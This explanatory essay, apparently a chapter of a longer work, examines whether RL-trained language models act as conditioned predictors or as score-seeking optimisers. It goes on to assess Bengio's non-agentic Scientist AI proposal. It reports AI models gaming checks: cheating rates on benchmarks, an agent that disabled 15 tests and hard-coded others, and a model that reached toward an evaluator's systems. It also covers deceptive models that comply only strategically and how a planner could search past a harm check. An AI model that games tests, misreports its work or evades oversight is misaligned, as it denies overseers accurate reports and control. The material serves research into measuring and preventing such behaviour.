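Yue and colleagues started a long dispute by comparing base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained on maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

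Lucky guesses do not explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school maths problems. The base model solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They concluded that training on checkable answers makes correct reasoning more frequent but does not add new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's output did add some.

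Exact conditioning on passing never loses a problem that the base model can solve. If the base model solves a problem 1 time in 100, the conditioned model solves it every time. A trained model that solves fewer problems than its base model, given equal tries, has therefore lost right answers that a filter would have kept. People often take this result as support for the view that reward training merely conditions the base model, but it conflicts with that view if the condition is passing. The view could still hold with a different condition. In the theory of Cheng and colleagues, training conditions the model on strategies that worked on the training problems, so a new problem that needs some other strategy becomes unsolvable.

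Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, nearly matched the single-attempt results of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on maths and beat them on some programming tests. They did this without training the model or checking any answers. They sampled each text with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its probability under the base model. To do this, their program repeatedly rewrites the text from a random point onwards and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions.

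Raising probabilities to the fourth power amounts to conditioning the base model on four independent attempts producing the same text word for word, because the chance that all four produce a given text is the fourth power of its probability. KL-penalised training has the same target distribution when the reward is the text's log-probability under the base model and β = 1/3. Neither the condition nor the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The method works where the base model's most probable reasoning is also right.

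That seems to fail on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same sampler on problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. Across 120 of these problems, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the problems from 2024 and 2025, the sampler did no better overall than taking the most likely token each time. On an easier set, the sampler raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%.

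Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Substituting the base model's most likely token at similar places helped much less. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain on these problems. This is ordinary conditioning with a one-word prompt. The rest of the gain depends on choices made later in the text.

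### Problems the base model never solved

Other experiments found that training can give a model abilities its base model lacked. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argued that prolonged training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this on a small model whose training data they knew completely. They invented rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters and trained the model from scratch on individual replacements. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The hard problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only by taking shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one step.

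The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. After reinforcement learning on easier problems, it could solve problems this hard within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues, who could check every step, found that the model first became reliable at single replacements and later combined them into valid shortcuts, which it reused. They saw a similar effect after training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

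Next-token training on the passing attempts alone improved faster at first, then levelled off. It also copied any invalid steps in those attempts, whereas GRPO discouraged steps that were more common among failures. The difference is puzzling, because for any single problem the average update has the same direction whether or not failures count. It probably comes from small samples and other training details, such as how much weight each problem gets, and it may also depend on the task. In an experiment on chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that dropping the failures made little difference.

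A shortcut that the model gives zero probability never appears in an attempt, so training cannot reinforce it. The pieces of any shortcut the model learned must have started with at least a low probability, as the diamonds did in the three-card game, where repeated conditioning reached perfect play. Many rounds of modest conditioning could therefore explain how a trained model solves a problem that the base model failed 1,024 times, even though no one could have found the solution by filtering the base model's output.

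Success within a large number of attempts, k, is also a poor guide to whether an ability is new. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises the rate to 1 in 1,000, that chance rises to 64%, which can look like a new ability although the model still fails almost every time. Cheng and colleagues found that on most maths tests, their trained models solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than the base model did. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the share of problems solved rose from 34% to 51%.

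They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used a faster search. But if the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its attempts, a sample of 16 will miss it almost half of the time.

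Newer base models make the dispute harder to apply to the safety argument. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that some recent base models solve difficult tasks without worked examples in the prompt, though infrequently. Its own base model had gone through a reasoning stage of training before such tests. If a base model has already learned from text made to teach reasoning, perhaps by other AI systems, then showing that it could already produce a solution does not show that a person would have written it.

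### How far training moves a model

Conditioning a base model on success, E, gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is −ln base(E) nats, where base(E) is the probability that the base model succeeds. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, a model that always solves it can therefore be only 2.3 nats away. If training has moved a model much further than that, it has changed the model in some way that success did not require.

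The experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough comparison. The hybrid of base and trained model solved 18% of the problems. It wrote 6,217 tokens per answer on average and took about 4% of them, or 249, from the trained model. The base model preferred a different token each time, so it gave the borrowed one a probability of at most a half. Each borrowed token therefore adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a total of at least 172 nats per answer. Conditioning the base model on something it does once in 10⁷⁵ answers would move it 172 nats.

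So the hybrid is very different from the base model conditioned on a right answer. The trained model could be closer, because at some of those points it may only slightly prefer its own token, whereas the hybrid always used it. But the trained model has clearly acquired habits that filtering for right answers would be unlikely to produce so uniformly. Its answers are twice as long as the base model's, nearly always begin with the same phrase, and contain "Wait" 5.7 times on average, compared with 0.3 before training. Some of this is probably unnecessary, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing words like "Wait" made answers shorter without making them less accurate.

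Large distances of this kind are compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning changes models relatively little. Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, to train a small model on maths, chemistry and tool use, and it kept nearly all its other abilities. Supervised training on fixed answers to the same level damaged those abilities. The model's divergence from the original on the new task predicted how much it forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a toy experiment and 71% in language models.

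In the toy experiment, a network was shown an image of a digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which always-correct distribution was closest to the original network's, which is the original distribution conditioned on being correct. Supervised training on labels from that distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning came close to the conditioned model but did not reach it. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

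The comparison becomes very difficult over long tasks. If a base model fails 1,024 times, its success rate is probably below 1 in 340, so conditioning on success would move it at least 5.8 nats from the base model, but the distance could just as well be 50. The success rate also depends on the prompt, because worked examples can substantially change a base model's scores. For an agent, the count should include only the tokens the model chose, not the computer's replies. Harmless changes of style also add up. At 0.01 nats per token, a run of 100,000 tokens is 1,000 nats from the base model, and a decision to delete a failing test might account for only five of them.

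### Who would cheat

A check can be wrong or easy to pass without doing the task, and models trained on checks often exploit these flaws. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many current models on 25 test scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (the lowest), 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often pick up the habit in training, where an attempt that satisfies the check earns the reward even if it skips the work.

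In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated computer system. All of them sometimes broke the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so AISI also attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them.

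Models that share a base model provide a cleaner comparison. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that measures success. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the rate of reward hacking was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the same base model using only reinforcement learning. However, in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a team with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit found it harder than expected to produce cheating through reinforcement learning, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily extend a cheat from one problem to another.

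A pure predictor conditioned on "the tests pass" would sometimes cheat, so cheating alone does not show that a model is an optimiser pursuing its score. Suppose a base model solves a programming task honestly in 1% of attempts and gets past the tests by a trick in 0.1%. Then 9% of the passing attempts are tricks, and the conditioned model will cheat in 9% of its answers. If a harder task lowers the honest rate to 0.01% and the trick rate stays the same, the share of tricks rises to 91%, and if the task is impossible, it reaches 100%.

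This predictor therefore cheats most on the hardest tasks, as one would also expect of an agent that wants to pass, so either hypothesis explains the following two results. In one of AISI's tests, where a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. According to Paper Notes, even models that almost never cheated in the benchmark did so on harder versions of its tasks.

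METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated, even though they disavowed cheating when asked and showed that they understood what users wanted. A predictor can also produce this behaviour, because its training data includes plenty of people who cheat while knowing that it is wrong.

Low cheating rates are equally ambiguous, because a conditioned predictor rarely cheats if cheating seldom passed the checks in training, and an agent rarely cheats if it expects to be caught. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate benefits its users, but it could come from stricter checks, separate training in honesty or the model recognising that it was being tested.

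### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A better test would check whether a model pursues the score when nothing in the training text shows anyone pursuing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They continued next-token training on two copies of a model, using thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

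Using opposite preferences matters because, if the documents described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might infer that users share it. To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A version from late in the run broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Across 14 coding tests with harmless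 questions of style, such as which quotation marks to use, late versions also followed the grader more than early ones did. Their responses to conflicts between other parties changed little.

This is much stronger evidence than a cheating rate. The late model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted, and reinforcement learning had strengthened that dependence. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

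The o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model, mostly on programming tasks. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. OpenAI reports that by the end of this kind of training, models' reasoning about tests and rewards was sometimes so elaborate that researchers could not tell whether a model thought it was in training.

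Researchers also disagree about how flexibly models pursue reward. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from a flexible pursuit of reward. A model that keeps overstating its success, even after a user has made clear that they don't want this, shows a reflex, since someone trying to please that user would stop. A researcher on the o3 study replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. nostalgebraist agreed that this happens in some situations, but held that it doesn't in most everyday use. One commenter suggested that long runs with few check-ins bring out this behaviour, and described telling a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, then finding that it had disabled 15 of them and hard-coded answers for 10 others.

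Another commenter doubted that reflexes and pursuit are sharply distinct, because more varied training could make reflexes respond to more of the situation until they amount to pursuit. That seems plausible, since a reflex that works only on familiar checks earns less reward than one that adjusts to new ones.

A model that flexibly pursues the grader's approval could still be a predictor. A model conditioned on "this attempt scored well" has to rely on its beliefs about what scores well. If invented documents change those beliefs, its predictions should change too, much as a decision transformer's moves depend on the requested score. The late o3 model could be such a predictor, conditioned on a grader's approval. The claim that it contains a predictor would then be true, but the assurances drawn from that claim would still fail.

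The reasoning these models write out further blurs the distinction between a predictor and an optimiser. A model that tries one approach, writes "Wait", finds a mistake and tries another is using the text to search for an answer that works. Even if the network is only predicting what a careful problem-solver would write next, the network and its text together select an output for how well it solves the problem, so the whole system is an optimiser.

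Developers could use gambles to distinguish a predictor conditioned on a high score from an agent that pursues one. In the earlier choice between keeping 1 point and betting, conditioning on good results favoured the bet even though it earned fewer points on average. Developers could use invented documents to describe a new kind of task in which a reckless method occasionally earns a very high score but does worse on average. A predictor conditioned on high scores should often choose the reckless method, because it is common among the best results, while an agent that maximises its average reward should avoid it. The gamble would have to be unlike any in training, because a model that has practised on real outcomes will know how often such bets fail.

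## Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals

A finished reasoning model's behaviour rarely shows whether it predicts text or pursues a score. Another approach is to choose a training method that gives the system no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain data and estimate how likely statements are to be true but take no actions. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

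In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio's team traces unwanted goals to both stages of current training. Training a system to imitate people can give it human drives, and rewarding it for approved answers can teach it to seek approval. The first problem also applies to conditioning, because a conditioned language model still predicts what people would write.

### Theories and probabilities

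In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. As in Solomonoff induction, short theories start with more weight, and theories that predict the data well gain weight. Given a question and a possible answer, the inference machine returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories by weight.

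Suppose two theories of equal length explain the trials of a new drug equally well. One implies that the drug harms 10% of patients, and the other that it harms nobody. Averaging the two predictions gives 5%. With ordinary training, a network can learn either theory, since both fit the data, and if it learned the second, it would confidently predict no risk.

No computer can average over every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues would train it partly on examples generated from the theories. Each consistent question has one correct answer, so more computing power should bring the network closer to it. In reward training, more computing power can instead help a system find ways to cheat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

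The argument for Scientist AI is that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would affect the world only through its answers. It would also keep no memory between questions, so a hidden agent would have to work out its situation again each time.

### Claims and facts

By this standard, a base model has no goals either. The two systems differ mainly in what they estimate. A base model estimates how likely people are to recommend bleach for wine stains, whereas Scientist AI would estimate whether bleach works.

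*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that would make this possible. Most documents become records that somebody made a claim, with the author, place and date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts. For example, the data might record that a forum user recommended bleach in 2024, but the system would have to estimate the effect of bleach on carpets as a hidden cause. If people praise bleach equally often whether or not it ruins carpets, no amount of praise changes that estimate, but one careful test could change it a great deal.

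Scientist AI is also meant to condition on a diamond actually being in the vault, whereas a prompt to a language model can specify only that the camera shows one.

Whether it could do so depends on what meaning the network learns for sentences stated as fact. For example, it might learn that "The diamond is there" means a respected expert would say the diamond is there. Bengio and colleagues reply that one real fact explains many records at once, including translations, contradictions and measurements, so a wrong meaning should fit those records less well and take more bits to describe. They present this as a premise that experiments should test.

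The reply is convincing for carpets, which people can inspect. It is weaker for questions that nobody can easily check, such as what an AI system intends or whether a plan will cause harm in ten years, because an expert's opinion may explain the records as well as the truth does. A safety check needs answers to questions of this kind.

The 2025 plan included adapting existing language models as a short-term measure, but the 2026 design starts from scratch. It specifies what converting documents into records must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a successful Scientist AI would keep all of a language model's predictive ability, since one could ask it how likely each possible token is to come next in a document. That may be true, but anyone who generated text this way would again be using a predictor of people.

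### Why prediction may be an easy goal to instil

Hubinger and colleagues argue that, among approaches that could be both safe and competitive, prediction is the easiest goal to instil. A capable system needs a detailed model of the world whatever its goal. Once it has that model, predicting the next token takes very little extra description to specify as a goal, much less than satisfying human preferences, which requires specifying what those preferences are or where to find them.

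The length of the description matters because a deceptive model does not have to store the goal its developers intended. It can have a simple long-term aim, infer from its model of the world what its trainers reward, and comply as long as doing so serves that aim.

If training favours short programs, a simple training goal makes a deceptive model less likely relative to an honest one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each extra bit halves a program's chances, and a deceptive model needs 20 bits beyond its world model to encode a simple long-term aim. If an honest model needs 200 bits to encode human preferences, the deceptive model is 2¹⁸⁰ times as likely, but if it needs only 20 bits to encode the prediction goal, the two are equally likely.

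Pretraining has two further advantages. It never directly rewards a model for planning ahead, and the model gains little from understanding its own situation, such as whether it is in training. A model would need that understanding to deceive. When a commenter questioned the second advantage, Hubinger replied that such understanding does improve prediction, but matters less in pretraining than in reinforcement learning.

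Models may still be able to detect some clues about their situation. LawZero describes experiments in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could easily identify which sentence the disturbance had affected, and could learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. One was dropout, which developers have used in training, so a model that recognised it might infer that it was being trained.

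Hubinger and colleagues have doubts about their own argument. People make long-term plans, so a model that predicts people well must contain mechanisms for planning. Gradient descent might repurpose these mechanisms to pursue goals of the model's own, especially if the model is later trained with rewards.

Hubinger and colleagues also worry about how a model generalises what its data source would record in new circumstances, for instance if no people were left to collect the data. An honest predictor's description needs extra bits to rule out a simulation run by a hostile AI. If it needs 30, the honest predictor in the example becomes a billion times less likely than the deceptive model. The deceptive model's description also has to specify how to measure progress towards its aim, so which model is more likely depends on which description is shorter. They suggest collecting data in as simple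 a way as possible to shorten the honest predictor's description.

Scientist AI's records include their sources, which should remove some of this guesswork. But its goal is probably harder to specify than next-token prediction, because that goal includes distinguishing claims from facts. The simplicity argument therefore supports an ordinary base model more directly than it supports Scientist AI.

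### A forecast that can start a bank run

Even a perfect predictor can affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank publishes a predictor's estimate of the chance of a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank fails. If the published estimate is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they panic and the chance is 95%.

A forecast of 30% is wrong, because publishing it makes the chance 5%. A forecast of 70% is also wrong, because publishing it makes the chance 95%. A forecast q confirms itself only if

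q = P( run, given that the bank publishes q )

and only 5% and 95% meet this condition.

Both forecasts are equally accurate. Across many such banks, 5% of those that published the low forecast would have a run, as would 95% of those that published the high one. Under the logarithmic penalty used in next-token training, each forecast has an average loss of 0.20 nats.

In a slightly different case, the forecast that causes a run would be the more accurate one. If panic made a run 99% likely, a forecast of 99% would have an average log loss of only 0.06 nats, because the outcome would be less uncertain. Developers who selected systems for accuracy on real outcomes would then end up with one that publishes the 99% forecast and ruins the bank.

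Bengio and colleagues therefore prohibit any training signal that depends on the effects of releasing a prediction. They call this consequence-invariant training. The system still learns to predict those effects, but developers may not use them to reward it or to choose between versions of it. Later events can enter the data for a future training run as ordinary records.

One of their examples shows how much freedom an accurate predictor can have. A number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that it goes up. Within limits of 25% and 75%, the actual chance equals whatever forecast is published, so every forecast in that range is correct. A system with a hidden preference for 100 could publish 75% when the number is below 100, 25% when it is above 100 and 50% when it is at 100. The number would eventually spend about 93% of its time within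 two steps of 100, and the forecasts would pass every accuracy check.

Bengio and colleagues define a consequence-invariant predictor as one that treats futures alike if they differ only by a reshuffling that leaves the prior probabilities unchanged. In this example, such a predictor must treat 100 and −100 as mirror images, so it cannot steer towards 100 from both sides. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

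The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has only one answer, but publishing the answer can make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 20% if nobody saw the forecast, and publishing 20% lowers it to 5%. For a shakier bank whose chance would be 60%, publishing 60% raises it to 95%. The method also fails if the data completely rule out the imagined situation. The condition then has a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero and any answer is allowed.

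In the 2026 design, a separate program chooses among self-confirming forecasts, using written criteria that people can audit. It might publish 5%, for example, because that forecast has the lowest predicted harm. This is a sensible choice, but the program is selecting an output for its effect, so it is acting as a small optimiser rather than predicting.

Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose a traffic jam is 90% likely, but publishing a chance of 50% or more leads enough drivers to avoid the road that the likelihood falls to 10%. Any published figure is then wrong by at least 40 percentage points, so the program can only give one of the least inaccurate.

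### Blocking an agent's action

Scientist AI could also check the actions of a separate agent. In the 2025 proposal, it estimates the probability that a proposed action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. If the probability exceeds a limit, the check blocks the action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch.

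Bengio and colleagues have since proposed comparing the action with doing nothing. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the check blocks an action if

ln( odds of harm with the action ) − ln( odds of harm without it ) ≥ α

where α is a limit that the developers set. If a patch raises the chance of a harmful failure from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the difference is 0.69, and a limit of 0.5 blocks it. In the example of the bank, with a 20% chance of a run if it publishes nothing, a forecast of 95% adds 4.3 and a forecast of 5% lowers the risk.

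This measure is stricter about small risks than large ones. Raising a risk from 1 in a million to 2 in a million also adds 0.69, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41 and passes. The design treats all probabilities below some minimum as equal to that minimum, which can exempt negligible risks. Developers could catch large risks by adding a limit on the probability itself, as in the 2025 version.

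The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw the patch fixes, blocking the patch may cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 approved actions adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and these effects add up, a risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes 96%. The safety argument therefore requires the total risk of all approved actions to stay below a second limit, which the check on individual actions does not guarantee.

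Provided that this requirement holds, they ask how likely training is to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind the check. Their main theorem states that

P( training produces a dangerous predictor ) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far they are from the correct probabilities. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep C small by giving no direct signal that favours dangerous predictors.

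To show why R might be tiny, they imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. They assume independence only for this illustration, and the theorem does not require it.

Such errors could easily have a common cause. If 1 in 1,000 predictors underestimates slow psychological harm in general, those predictors might make all 10,000 errors, and R would be about 1 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors follow directions that barely affect the training loss, and that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice. The theorem shows what developers would have to establish but does not yet provide a usable estimate of risk.

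The Scientist AI proposal requires the checker to be at least as capable as the agent, since otherwise the agent could outwit it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that anyone who had a trustworthy system that capable would seem to have no need for the untrusted agent. Bengio and colleagues want the check partly because they expect companies to deploy agents whatever the risks. The agent could also still be useful in practice, because a system can judge a patch without being built to write one.

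### From predictor to planner

A short program can turn any good predictor into an agent. It lists possible actions, queries the predictor for the probability that each will achieve some goal, carries out the best one and includes the result in the next query. Even if the predictor has no goals, the two together select actions for their outcomes over several steps. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 proposal that users could build such an agent deliberately or by accident.

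Such a program also seeks out the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the check wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 harmful plans. It will stop a single harmful plan 99.9% of the time, but if the program tries 1,000 harmful variants and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

The 2025 proposal argues that a theory containing a hidden agenda needs a longer description and therefore starts with less weight. Ten extra bits reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024. This protects someone who simply reads a forecast, because the theory hardly affects the average across theories. It gives less protection to someone who searches for the action with the most attractive forecast, because the search may favour actions for which an unlikely theory predicts extremely good results. Cohen and colleagues made a similar point about optimisers that amplify a predictor's small probabilities,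 and proposed a predictor that asks for help as a remedy.

Bengio and colleagues reply that any goals in their design would be written in ordinary, readable code, and that the harm check would apply to each action. This is an improvement over goals hidden in a network's parameters, but readable goals can still be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that withstood optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They consider an imperfect definition good enough because only the check uses it. That is reasonable as long as nothing searches for ways past the check, but rewarding a strong planner for getting things done would encourage that search. Their safety argument covers the predictor and excludes agents that people build on top of it.

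Scientific research may need a less dangerous kind of planning. Suppose two theories about malaria are equally likely. An experiment gives no information about which is right if both predict the same result, but it gives about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if they predict opposite results with near certainty. The 2025 proposal would use such values to suggest experiments for people to carry out, after a check for danger. This still selects experiments by a score, but the score measures knowledge gained, and people decide whether to run them. The design would also have to exclude experiments that gain information by tampering with its source.

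### Competing with agents

Companies already sell agents that do whole tasks. In an interview reported in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs, still prefer autonomous agents. A predictor can estimate the probability that a given program works, but that is of little use to someone who wants a working program unless something else writes it.

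LawZero would combine a generator that proposes ideas with a neutral estimator that judges them. The 2026 design also lets outside code search databases, run simulations and pass the results to the predictor. If the system learns which tools to use, it must be rewarded only for better predictions, not for what happens in the world.

That restriction could limit the system's capabilities, since today's coding agents owe much of their skill to rewards for success. Bengio and colleagues state that training the predictor through interaction and feedback on outcomes would bring back the pressure their design is meant to remove. Developers could train only the generator this way, but it would then be an ordinary untrusted agent, and the predictor would mainly be used to check it.

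The 2025 proposal gives a reason to hope that predictors could keep up with agents. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo became superhuman by learning from games generated from those rules. A system with a good world model could likewise generate its own training examples, so it should need less real data than a language model. But AlphaGo was trained to win the games it generated, so its success depended on optimisation as well as synthetic data. There is also no similarly short set of rules for real-world things such as carpets or banks.

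The approach is also at an earlier stage than its competitors. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it planned to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale, using computing resources that NVIDIA had donated.

A checker would not have to outperform agents, though. A hospital or a bank might pay for one because an agent's mistakes are expensive, and regulators could require one. Bengio and colleagues also hope that governments will agree more easily on limits for dangerous agents if people can get many of the benefits of AI without them. A forecasting system that helped researchers choose better experiments could strengthen the case for such limits, even if it wrote no code.
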